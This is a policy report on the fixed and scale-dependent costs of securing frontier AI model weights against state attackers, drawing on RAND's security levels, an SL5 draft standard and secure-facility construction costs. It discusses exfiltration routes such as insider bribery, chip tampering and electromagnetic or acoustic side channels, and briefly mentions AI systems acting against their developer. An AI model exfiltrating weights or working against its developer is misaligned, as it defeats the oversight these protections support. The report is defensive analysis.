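# Fixed and scale-dependent costs of protecting frontier AI model weights from states

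## What protection against states means, and how costs can scale

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text or solves problems well. The weights of the largest models take up a terabyte or more. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model, so foreign intelligence services have good reason to want the weights of frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

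Keeping the weights from state intelligence services requires shielded buildings, special hardware, expert staff and slower ways of working. Some of these cost about the same for every developer, while others cost more with each added chip or employee. The balance between the two determines whether a large developer can protect its models for a smaller fraction of its budget than a small one.

### What a thief gains

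Running a trained model is cheap compared with training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, both from the 2023 generation of models. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

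The thief also needs chips, some engineering skill, and the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that the weights fit into. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, called these "fairly small potatoes" in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). The developer can't monitor a stolen copy, and further training can remove its built-in refusals.

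A thief who steals a model's weights doesn't get everything the developer paid for. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND study, distinguishes the weights, which a thief can use at once, from the know-how that produced them, which would help the thief build the next model. Part of a developer's research budget buys that know-how, and the weights reveal only some of it.

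Theft is also worth less if running the model becomes the main cost. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a case where the computing used for training levels off near that of GPT-4 while the computing used to run models grows a hundredfold. The thief then saves only the price of training a GPT-4-class model, which falls about fourfold a year, and still faces a much larger bill for using it at commercial scale. The argument holds if training does level off, but it matters most to a thief who is short of chips. A state with large data centres can pay the running costs, and someone who wants the model for a single attack needs little computing.

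Nevo said that whether a stolen model goes out of date depends on the thief's purpose. A state trying to catch up might still gain years. If the worry is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, a better model a few months later does not reduce that risk.

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This is only weakly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

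The size of the files gives the defender one advantage. Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich point out in IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation. RAND suggests, among other measures, a server that lets out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, at which rate a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to steal. RAND advises defenders to assume that a tenth of the file, or less, might be enough for a thief, but even a tenth would take 28 years. A capable attacker will therefore try to get around the limit by bribing an employee, tampering with a chip before delivery, reading the equipment's electromagnetic emissions or walking out with a drive. Protection against states has to cover construction, purchasing and hiring as a result, which is why it costs so much more than good software.

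### Five attackers and five levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level for each, SL1 to SL5. The levels are cumulative, so a firm at SL4 has also done everything in SL1 to SL3.

| Attacker class | Level meant to stop it | Who it includes | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | SL1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
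| OC2 | SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

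The last step, to OC5, is the largest in absolute terms, with ten times the people and a hundred times the money. An OC5 operation is roughly comparable to 1,000 people spending years on one target, with a total budget of up to $1 billion. Their expertise in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields is years ahead of anything public. They can draw on legal cover, the interception of communications networks, and infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades. The most capable states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, according to RAND, but only a handful of operations get OC5 treatment.

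SL5 is the level of protection against that attacker. RAND chose much weaker wording for it than for the first four levels. Systems at those levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach, but it described two ways to store the weights. One is a network with no connection to the outside world, from which no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave in any form. The other is a tamper-proof device, not yet developed, that can run the model but cannot output its weights. Protection must match what the American government requires for its most closely held secrets, including TEMPEST protection, the shielding and power filtering that stop equipment from leaking information through its emissions. Staff may not break a security rule even to restart a system that has failed.

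A non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force has since begun turning this into a standard. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), keeps RAND's definition of the attacker and divides the protected area in two. Research and development take place in an SL5 Network, which is cut off from the internet. The network contains one or more Weight Enclaves, much more isolated zones for the machines that handle the protected weights directly.

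The number of independent security layers a firm needs rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND counts a layer as independent if the security team believes it would hold after an attacker had completely defeated all the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, they count the whole system as having failed. RAND requires more layers at higher levels because attackers there have more zero-days, which are software flaws the vendor does not yet know about. At SL3 the defender must expect an attacker to have one occasionally. At SL4 the attacker has many, and at SL5 it can produce new ones quickly.

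Staffing and guarding requirements also rise with the security level. An SL3 security team has at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the firm's headcount, whichever is larger. An SL4 team has about 100 people or more, at least ten of them with first-hand experience of state-level attackers. SL5 adds a dedicated group that hunts for zero-days. SL3 requires at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between public space and the machines. At SL5, several armed guards are on duty at all times, and nobody may work on the system alone.

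RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The eight layers are a compromise between informed people, so any cost estimate based on them is at least as uncertain as the layers themselves.

### Five kinds of cost

Eight layers of protection need not cost four times as much as two. Engineers can design a software layer once and extend it cheaply to another thousand machines, but a layer of steel enclosures requires a new enclosure for every rack. Comparing firms therefore requires knowing what makes each cost grow. A chain of pharmacies illustrates the possibilities.

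The chain needs someone who knows the law on controlled drugs, whether it has three shops or three hundred. This is a firm-level fixed cost, which each firm pays once whatever its size. For an AI developer, these costs include the minimum team of security experts and the design of the secure system.

Per-site costs recur with each secure facility, and include the perimeter, the guards and the official inspection that approves the building. These costs rise in jumps, because a developer that doubles its stock of chips may fit them into one larger site or may have to open a second.

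Some security costs grow with the number of chips, just as a pharmacy's spending on tamper-evident seals grows with the number of bottles. Shielded racks and the computing power used for encryption are both per-compute costs. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for shielded enclosures around Weight Enclave systems that process protected models, so the cost of shielding depends on how many of a firm's chips are inside an enclave.

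Vetting and monitoring are per-person costs for AI developers, like a background check on each new pharmacist. The draft standard makes both more thorough as an employee's access increases.

The last kind, a slowdown cost, is the value of the research and computing time that a developer loses to its security rules, so it never appears on a bill. At SL4, for instance, RAND wants any change to the code that handles the weights to wait at least 24 hours, so that several people can see it and object. If rules like this delay all research by the same fraction, the loss grows in proportion to the research budget.

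Some costs are fixed for small firms but grow with headcount for large ones. For SL3, RAND's staffing rule requires 24 security staff or 5 percent of headcount, whichever is larger, so the requirement is fixed up to 480 employees and grows with headcount after that. SL4 includes everything in SL3 but has a minimum of 100 security staff, so its requirement starts to grow at 2,000 employees. Above that size, the required share of security staff stops falling as the firm grows.

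### The security share

A firm's security share is what it spends on security in a year divided by what it spends on training that year, which allows comparison between firms of different sizes. Training spending covers all the computing for research experiments and training runs, including runs that never lead to a product. A slowdown cost counts as security spending at its estimated value, and a building counts at its cost per year of use.

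If one firm spends $100 a year on training and another spends $1,000, a fixed security cost of $10 is 10 percent of the first firm's training spending and 1 percent of the second's. A proportional cost of 5 cents per training dollar is $5 for the first firm and $50 for the second, or 5 percent for both. Together, the two costs equal 15 percent of the smaller firm's training spending and 6 percent of the larger firm's.

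A third firm that spends $10,000 would have a share of 5.1 percent. Growing from $100 to $1,000 lowers the share by nine percentage points, but growing tenfold again lowers it by less than one. However much a firm grows, its share stays above 5 percent. So whether fixed costs give a large developer a meaningful advantage depends on how large those costs are relative to the training budgets of the firms being compared.

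### Why a state attacker may set a minimum

One reason to expect a substantial fixed cost in protection against states is that a state decides how much to spend on stealing a model by what the model is worth to it. A model of a given capability is worth the same to the thief whether its owner employs 300 people or 30,000, so both owners face the same 1,000 experts and the same budget of up to $1 billion. RAND likewise defined its security levels by the attacker they must stop. The eight layers and the minimum of 100 security staff apply to any organisation that aims for SL5, whatever its size.

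The firm's own stake in the model does not set this minimum either. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a successful attack, and that a company that spends heavily on security when its competitors do not will fall behind them. A firm may therefore choose to spend far less than SL5 requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to protection against crime syndicates and insiders, which is roughly SL3, and that others had made no public commitment.

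The attacker's budget is a poor guide to the size of the minimum, though, and a $1 billion attack does not imply a $1 billion defence. RAND also warns that states reuse their tools, so each further operation costs them much less than developing the capability did. And a large firm has more to defend. Nevo calculated that if 50 employees can read the weights, and the firm is 98 percent sure of each one, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is only about 36 percent. A firm that gives more employees access as it grows takes on more risk and has to pay for more vetting and monitoring on top of the minimum.

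The argument covers only firms that hold a model worth a top-priority operation, and states mount few of those. A small company whose best model is well behind the frontier is unlikely to face one, so it has little reason to buy SL5 at any price. Thiergart and colleagues let each organisation decide which of its models pass the capability thresholds for SL5 protection, and a company with no such model has no weights to put in an enclave. It may still attract the more routine OC4 operations, against which RAND's benchmark is four layers and the same 100 security staff.

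## What the published estimates say

Whether that minimum gives large developers an advantage depends on how much it costs, and very little about that is public. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups published long lists of what protection against states requires. Only one of the main publications gives a dollar figure for any of these requirements. The figure is "tens of billions" for a set of secure data centres, and most of that money would probably pay for the data centres themselves rather than their security.

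### A list of measures without prices

RAND's 2024 report contains the broadest public list of what a firm would have to buy. Its researchers interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. The others were government security specialists, people from the security industry, independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two insider-threat specialists.

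The researchers asked these experts to score how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each of 38 methods of attack, which produced 190 scores. The experts used a five-point scale, with each point covering a band of 20 percentage points, and later argued over the scores in workshops. Nobody scored the cost of the defences. Cost comes up once in the questions RAND used for its first interviews, when the interviewer asks which measures the expert would most advocate given their benefits and costs.

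Most of the dollar figures in the RAND report concern attackers. They include $180 for a USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device, and a budget of at least $3.7 billion for the US Defense Department's cyber operations in 2020. The report describes the defender's budget qualitatively. At SL3, the outside testers get "significant funding". At SL4, the firm makes a "significant investment" in advanced security systems and devotes a "nonnegligible portion" of its annual budget to information security.

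A firm could read "nonnegligible" as 1 percent or as 10 percent. A rule stated as a share of the budget also cannot be used to estimate fixed costs, because a firm of any size can follow it by spending in proportion. The staffing rules are more useful because they include minimum numbers of staff, although RAND does not give a size for the team it adds at SL5 to look for flaws.

The report makes a few judgements about relative cost. RAND put criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees in the same attacker class because robust defences against them need similar investment, even though the measures differ. It also compared ways of letting engineers work with the weights at SL3. An isolated network gives engineers the most freedom but costs more than a restricted software interface and is harder to scale.

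RAND's most general statement is that cost and effort "rise significantly as the security levels increase". It bases this on its lists of measures, which get longer and more demanding at each level. Such lists can't show how steep the rise is, which a developer would want to know.

The experts also disagreed widely about how beneficial, necessary or costly the SL4 and SL5 measures would be, and the measures likely to hurt productivity were the most controversial. For example, they heatedly debated limiting how fast data can leave the systems that have access to the weights. Some thought a limit would be very useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and would severely harm that work. RAND describes the disagreement but does not give a numerical range.

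Ordinary cloud prices don't show what the higher security levels would cost. At SL1 and SL2, a firm that rents from a standard cloud provider gets guards and controlled building access as part of the rent. From SL3 up, RAND does not allow the machines that hold the weights to be shared with other organisations. At SL4, the firm's hardware needs at least a separate room, and RAND suspects that only a specially tailored cloud service could meet the requirements. A small developer that had relied on its cloud contract for security would have to pay for much of it directly at these levels.

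### What "tens of billions" would buy

The only dollar figure for SL5 comes from Nevo, who led the same study. In a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, Nevo proposed a national programme to make SL5 available to the government and industry. The programme would include building full-scale SL5 data centres, which Nevo wrote would require "tens of billions in funding".

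Government agencies would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, including whether they could convert existing buildings. They would then pay for small pilot sites that can run models but not carry out pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. The pilots would test the technology, run sensitive work for government clients, and provide emergency protection for models that turn out to need it after training. The government and companies would build at full scale only after the pilots.

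IFP's version of the proposal doesn't break down the sum or explain how Nevo arrived at it. It doesn't state how many sites the money would pay for or how much computing capacity they would hold. It also gives no price for the rest of the programme, which includes research on tamper-resistant chips, tools for rewriting insecure software, and quarterly exercises in which American intelligence agencies attack important AI systems.

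The figure is probably the price of whole data centres. Nevo gives it for the construction of the facilities and lists chip manufacturers and cloud providers among the partners. The contrast with the pilots suggests that the full-scale sites could also handle pretraining, which takes very large numbers of chips. Nevo also does not subtract what the same computing capacity would cost in an ordinary building.

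The size of the sum supports the same conclusion. According to Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas*, some analysts expect the largest cloud companies' capital spending to pass $1 trillion by 2027. "Tens of billions" could mean anything from $20 billion to $90 billion, or 2 to 9 percent of that amount. Companies already spend sums of this size on computing without SL5 protection.

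Suppose the total is $50 billion. If SL5 protection adds 5 percent to the price of an ordinary data centre, security accounts for about $2.4 billion of the total. If it adds 50 percent, security accounts for about $16.7 billion, seven times as much. The published figure is consistent with either amount.

Security's share of a developer's training spending depends on the difference in price between a secure data centre and an ordinary one with the same capacity. Treating the whole $50 billion as a security cost would count the chips in both the security cost and the training spending. The feasibility study could supply the price difference, since Nevo wants the study to set out detailed construction requirements.

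The proposal also raises the question of who would pay. The government would own the full-scale sites and public-private partnerships would operate them, an arrangement modeled on the Department of Energy's national laboratories. If several developers used one site, they could split the cost of the perimeter and guards, which would reduce the cost disadvantage for small developers.

Even at a shared site, each developer would need its own protected hardware, because RAND's rules on separate machines and rooms would still apply. Sharing would therefore spread part of the per-site cost but leave most of the per-compute cost unchanged. The proposal also leaves open whether the government would charge developers for the space.

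### A standard with 43 controls

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard, published in March 2026, is much closer to something a builder could price. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. The draft has 43 controls, each a single requirement such as two-person approval for sensitive commands. Eleven deal with system boundaries and communications, nine with the supply chain, five with purchasing and development, and five with the integrity of software and data. The other 13 cover areas such as access, buildings and staff.

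None of the 43 has a price. The only sum of money in the draft is the attacker's budget of up to $1 billion.

Pricing every control in this first draft would not give the full cost of SL5, because the draft concentrates on measures that firms must plan years ahead, such as building facilities, buying hardware and training specialised staff. Thiergart and colleagues expect a complete standard to add most of the controls in existing high-security rules, including those the Defense Department applies to cloud systems that hold secret information.

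The draft also leaves several expensive details undecided, including whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and how strongly the shielded racks must block emissions. It does not settle whether a firm's own certification of a site gives enough assurance or whether the government would have to inspect it. In many other places each organisation sets its own values, so two firms could follow the draft and face very different costs.

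The lack of prices probably isn't due to a lack of knowledge. Thiergart and colleagues drew on nine months of workshops and research, with a technical group of about 100 people from AI developers, government and data centre companies. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, who presumably know what their own firms spend. The Task Force set out to define requirements, and its contributors may not have been free to share budgets.

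The Task Force's goal also affects when a firm would pay. The goal is for developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the project, gives a range of three to six months for activation.

An option like this costs money even if the firm never uses it, because the firm would have to build suitable sites and order suitable chips years in advance. The costs of extra guards and slower work would begin mainly at activation, so a yearly security budget could look small just before activation and large just after it. The draft doesn't separate these two kinds of spending.

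How much a firm still has to pay also depends on how secure it already is. In a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. Thiergart stressed that this was a personal estimate that no one had stated publicly. If it is right, the cost of reaching SL5 includes most of the cost of SL3 and SL4. A developer that has already hired 100 security staff would need to spend less.

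### Protection that covers more than weights

Even a priced version of the standard would not give the cost of protecting weights alone, because Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect AI research, software, and the data that goes into and comes out of the models. They want to prevent sabotage as well as theft.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that keeping the know-how behind the models from the most capable states could require much the same measures: isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. They leave each organisation to weigh the value of the know-how against the cost of protecting it.

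A firm that keeps its weights and its research in the same building needs only one perimeter. An estimate that charged the perimeter's full cost to the weights would overstate what protecting them adds to the firm's spending, while one that left it out because the firm needs it anyway would understate the cost of weight security. A comparison between firms has to apply the same rule to each, and the simplest rule is to count the full cost of shared measures.

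Security costs also depend on the type of site. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines existing security standards for a data centre with a single owner and a single tenant that trains frontier models. It warns that the problems multiply when other chip designs, forms of ownership and uses are considered. The cost of securing one purpose-built training site would therefore be a poor guide for a developer that rents computing from several cloud companies.

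### How SL5 went from impossible to buildable

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" because several requirements still needed development. It had deliberately left out measures that needed novel research or might turn out to be infeasible. RAND did not think off-the-shelf products and standard practices could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. No one had built the tamper-proof device meant to run models for customers, and some measures would probably need help from national security agencies.

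Two years later, RAND was more optimistic about the narrower task of protecting models after training. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes that SL5 facilities for inference (running trained models) can be built today with proven technologies.

Their design divides the system into strictly separated parts. Data diodes, which let information through in only one direction, control the flow between them. The designers keep features to a minimum and use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most critical components behave as specified. Users have to accept limited connectivity, unchanging software and restricted physical access. RAND acknowledges that these constraints make the centres unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

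The two conclusions are compatible because RAND's 2024 verdict covered far more, spanning five settings: training, research, a firm's own use of its models, public access over the internet, and copies that run on a customer's premises. Training and research are probably the hardest to secure, because researchers keep changing the code that touches the weights. RAND noted in 2024 that popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings give full access to the weights, which breaks its rules even at SL3. A centre that runs a finished model on fixed software avoids most of these problems.

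"Can be built today" means only that the components exist. RAND recommends that interested parties begin detailed design and prototyping, so the engineering is still to be done. A price for the components would not include the work of combining and testing them. RAND's summary of the report contains no cost estimate.

A month earlier, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) had called securing weights against top-tier attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. The paper proposes special hardware that would keep the weights in its custody, partly for sensitive settings where confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, is not enough. It does not consider such hardware a complete solution.

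A developer would have to pay for a secure inference centre on top of protecting the training site. Training creates the weights, so a state that steals them from the training site has no need to attack the inference centre. RAND made the general point in 2024 that an attacker can steal any less secure copies of the weights, however good the security is elsewhere.

A government that wants to run an existing model safely may care mainly about future theft, or about sabotage of the system it relies on. For that purpose, the price of an inference centre could be close to the total cost. Any estimate from the planned prototypes will also need careful interpretation, because it would show what secure use costs, while the share of a frontier developer's spending that goes to security depends at least as much on training and research.

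### Why developers publish so little

AI companies' safety frameworks are voluntary policies in which a developer promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. In 2024, RAND found that these frameworks did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. Without such plans, nobody can work out what the measures would cost.

Nevo described two examples a year later. Google DeepMind planned to apply SL2 to models that substantially increased the ability to cause a mass casualty event. OpenAI had not committed to specific security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. A company can promise to reach a security level without publishing a budget for it, and a promise to reach SL2 is little evidence of what SL5 would cost.

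Secrecy is also part of the explanation. RAND accepts that developers cannot responsibly share some information about their security, and its SL4 measures require firms to treat important details of the system that protects the weights as sensitive. An itemised budget could show an attacker which defences a firm has bought and which it has put off. A firm could publish its total yearly spending, or a range, without much risk because that would reveal much less.

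Even an honest budget would omit some costs, such as those of delay. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) used a financial model of data centres to estimate that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. The estimate covers any delay, such as a long wait for a grid connection. If security rules delayed a site's opening, part of the loss would be a security cost, but the figure of "tens of billions" for construction doesn't identify any such cost.

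The table below compares the main sources. The Carnegie figure measures delay rather than security spending.

| Source | Figure | What it covers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | No price. Security team of 24 people or 5 percent of headcount at SL3, about 100 people at SL4 | Measures for all five levels, in training, research and use | Cost of each measure, size of the SL5 team, range of the experts' cost estimates |
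| Nevo, 2025 | "Tens of billions" of dollars | Construction of full-scale, government-owned SL5 data centres | Number and size of sites, extra cost compared with ordinary data centres, running costs, method |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | No price | 43 controls that need long preparation | Remaining controls, several technical specifications, split between preparation and activation |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 2026 | Each firm weighs its own costs | Protection of the know-how behind models | Overlap with the cost of protecting weights |
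| RAND, August 2026 | No price in the summary | SL5 data centres that run trained models | Training and research, cost of design and prototypes |
| Carnegie Endowment, 2026 | More than $500 million for a one-year delay | An illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre, whatever the cause of the delay | How much delay security would cause |

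## The secure site: how much goes inside it and what it costs to build

How much more a secure data centre costs than an ordinary one depends first on how much a firm puts inside the secure area. A firm could secure only the machines that hold the weights of its best models. It could also include its research computers, code and researchers' offices, in which case the secure area might cover most of the company.

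### What goes inside

The draft SL5 standard takes its building rules from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which governs the rooms where American agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues want firms to apply only part of the directive. A firm guarding only against theft of weights and encryption keys can apply less of it than one also guarding against sabotage, stolen research ideas and AI systems that act against their developer. The draft doesn't list which rules the first firm could skip, so nobody can yet estimate the difference in cost.

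The Weight Enclave has to hold the machines for training, inference, fine-tuning and studying a model's inner workings. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, and programmers may not write and run code interactively. Other research can happen in the SL5 Network around it. For example, an AI model in the enclave might propose an experiment, which then runs on confined machines in that network.

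A machine kept outside the enclave doesn't need a shielded rack or certain special chip features, but it still has to be in the secure building. All SL5 Network hardware must sit in a "Red Zone", a hardened area built to the ICD 705 rules. Only "Black Zones", which have no network path to protected information, are exempt from those rules. Any place from which staff use the network must also be in a Red Zone, and Thiergart and colleagues give a remote office in San Francisco as an example. Putting an office in a Red Zone raises staffing costs, because anyone who enters without an escort needs the highest of the draft's five vetting levels.

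A firm can therefore save on construction mainly by moving work into a Black Zone. This is easy for sales or payroll but much harder for research, which the draft protects along with the weights.

RAND's 2026 design for a secure inference centre covers much less. It includes only trained models and the equipment to run them, in separate parts joined by one-way links. RAND calls the approach "vertically integrated" because the same security goals guide every level of the design, from the overall concept down to the circuits.

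*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a slide deck by a RAND researcher and a consultant, describes how a team can arrive at a design like this. Comer and Young list the steps in a generic data centre's work, as if it were a factory. They then remove every step and feature the mission doesn't need, and define what each remaining controller may do. Their version has fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight limits on the physical materials brought in. It also tolerates delays and works only intermittently.

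These choices probably make the building cheaper and the design more expensive. With few people on site, the centre needs little secure office space and few entrances. If users can wait for answers, it may also need less backup power. But Comer and Young chose a custom, special-purpose design, and concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside". The design cost is closer to a firm-level fixed cost, because a firm pays for custom engineering before it installs the first chip and could spread that cost over ten identical centres.

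The draft standard can't make the same tradeoff because it has to support training and research as well. It also lists keeping the protected systems available as a goal, alongside secrecy.

### What the building needs

A secure site starts with layers of security around the building, such as a fence, controlled entrances and restricted areas around the Red Zone. These are meant to make guards more likely to notice an intruder early. They are a per-site cost, though a larger site needs a longer fence. Ordinary data centres already have fences and badge readers, so only the cost of upgrading these counts as a security premium.

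The Red Zone's walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, and the draft bans windows except where safety codes require them. Most of the barrier's cost depends on the size of the building. The floor and ceiling grow in proportion to the hall's area, but the walls grow more slowly. A square hall with four times the area needs only twice the length of wall.

Each pipe, duct and cable entering a secure site makes a hole that needs protecting. The Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), a manual for American military projects, covers sealed openings, inspection ports and metal bars across ducts. An office needs few large openings, but a data centre full of AI chips needs a lot of power and cooling, so the cost of protecting its openings probably rises with its power use in megawatts.

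Acoustic protection also depends on the size of the enclosure. The draft calls for Sound Group 3 or 4, two grades of soundproofing. At Group 3, someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it. This makes sense for meeting rooms, but the threat in a server hall is a hidden device that could send data as ultrasound.

The draft applies TEMPEST protection to the Red Zone's shell and power supply, and bans wireless devices inside. The shell needs this protection because signals can pass through an ordinary wall. In *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on AI risk, cites an experiment that used standard memory chips to send 100,000 bits per second through 15 centimetres of concrete. At that speed, a one-terabyte model would take about two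 and a half years to leave the building, but an encryption key would take a few thousandths of a second.

Shielding costs grow with the surface area of the enclosure, and power filtering costs grow with the electricity supply, so neither is fixed for the firm. Almost all of this spending is on top of the cost of ordinary construction. The Foundation for American Innovation found that, outside classified settings, current data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emissions.

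The draft requires a vestibule with two interlocking doors at every entrance to the Red Zone, so that nobody can follow an authorised person inside. Sensors check that only one person is in the vestibule, and that person must prove their identity in more than one way. The cost depends on the number of entrances, so doubling the size of a hall may not increase it, but adding a second building does.

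Intrusion alarms cover every entry point, with motion detectors inside. If protected material is left in the open, someone must respond to an alarm within five minutes. The limit is 15 minutes if the material is locked in approved containers whenever the room is empty. A running server can't be locked in a safe, so a data hall would probably have to meet the five-minute limit. Guards based in the nearest city would then be too far away to arrive in time, so each site would need its own.

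Unlike the other items here, guards are paid for by the shift. Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time guards after allowing for leave and training. At an assumed $100 an hour for pay, benefits, equipment and supervision, one post costs $876,000 a year and ten cost about $8.8 million.

Cables that carry Weight Enclave traffic out of the Red Zone have to run through hardened conduit with alarms, even when the traffic is encrypted and going only to the building next door. The cost depends on the number and length of the links, so a compact campus is cheaper to connect.

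Finally, someone has to approve the finished site. In government projects, an accrediting official reviews a construction security plan and a checklist, with an addendum on TEMPEST. The draft assigns this approval to the firm's chief security officer or a site security manager. The firm can develop the expertise and templates once, but each site needs its own inspections.

### What comparable buildings cost

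The best public source on the security premium is the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), which expired in 2014. A SCIF is a room or building that meets the ICD 705 rules. The guidance gives military planners a quick way to budget for one. They start with the price per square foot of an ordinary office building and add percentages for size, shielding and threat. One set of percentages covers construction, and the other covers a security team that watches the work to make sure nobody plants anything in the building.

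| Feature of the secure space | Added for construction | Added for security supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 square feet | 60% | 40% |
| 5,000 to 50,000 square feet | 40% | 30% |
| 50,000 square feet or more | 30% | 20% |
| TEMPEST shielding | 100% | 20% |
| Acoustic protection, no shielding | 30% | 10% |
| Low or medium technical threat | 0% | 50% |
| High threat, building not very vulnerable | 0% | 70% |
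| Critical or high threat, or a very vulnerable building | 0% | 90% |
| Labour, for any site in the continental United States | 10% | 0% |

Secure space in a large shielded building in the highest threat category costs 3.7 times as much as ordinary office space, because of additions of 140 percent for construction and 130 percent for supervision. In a large unshielded building in the lowest threat category, it costs 2.5 times as much.

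Shielding is the largest single item, and it adds the same percentage at every size. The discount for larger buildings is modest in comparison and stops growing at 50,000 square feet. For a shielded building in the top threat category, going from the smallest size to the largest cuts the total surcharge from 320 to 270 percent of the office price. Nearly all of a frontier developer's halls would be in the largest category, so on these figures a firm with a gigawatt of chips gets no larger discount per square foot than one with a hundred megawatts.

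The Corps' own example shows how much the choice of scope matters. A brigade headquarters of 43,400 square feet costs $7.0 million without security. Turning 7,500 square feet of it into a SCIF, without shielding and at the lowest threat level, adds $1.5 million for construction and $1.7 million for supervision. Securing 17 percent of the floor area therefore raises the cost of the building by 46 percent.

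The extra cost of securing a data centre can be estimated per megawatt by multiplying the surcharge in dollars per square foot by the floor area a megawatt needs. Applying these multiples to the data centre's price would be a mistake, because much of that price is for transformers, generators and cooling, which a thicker wall doesn't make more expensive.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Government Computing Facility* describes a planned classified data centre that would be built to ICD 705, with about 329,000 square feet and 70 to 100 megawatts of power and cooling. That is 3,300 to 4,700 square feet per megawatt, including a three-storey block for staff. The Corps' example uses an office price of $252.40 per square foot, so a 270 percent surcharge comes to $681 per square foot. Multiplying that by the floor area per megawatt gives a security premium of about $2.2 million to $3.2 million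 per megawatt in 2012 prices. If construction prices have doubled since then, the premium is now $4.5 million to $6.4 million per megawatt.

This range is rough. It may be too high, because the office price in the example is for a small space and large spaces usually cost less per square foot. Commercial AI data centres may also fit more computing into the same floor area, which would lower the estimate further. But the Corps had offices in mind, and a data hall has far more power lines and cooling pipes to filter and seal, which could raise the cost.

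Prices for whole secure buildings are more recent but harder to use, because a firm would have to subtract the price of an ordinary building to find the premium for security. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, a 2025 trade magazine article, gives $350 to $1,000 per square foot for SCIFs. The National Security Agency's *FY 2026 Military Construction Project Data* (2025) budgets $751 per square foot for a 760,000-square-foot operations building at Fort Meade, Maryland.

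Subtracting the standard price of a facility from the price of a secure one would count the intrusion alarm as a security cost but miss the conduits, racks and trays installed for it. The standard prices in the Department of Defense's *DoD Facilities Pricing Guide* (2026) already include those, but not the alarm or its installation. They also leave out cybersecurity, electronic security systems and any protection against terrorism above the minimum.

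The best-known classified data centre is in Utah. The National Security Agency's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011) describes a site of one million square feet with 100 to 200 permanent employees. Army Technology, a trade publication, reports that the site needs 65 megawatts of power, so the $1.2 billion price works out to about $18.5 million per megawatt.

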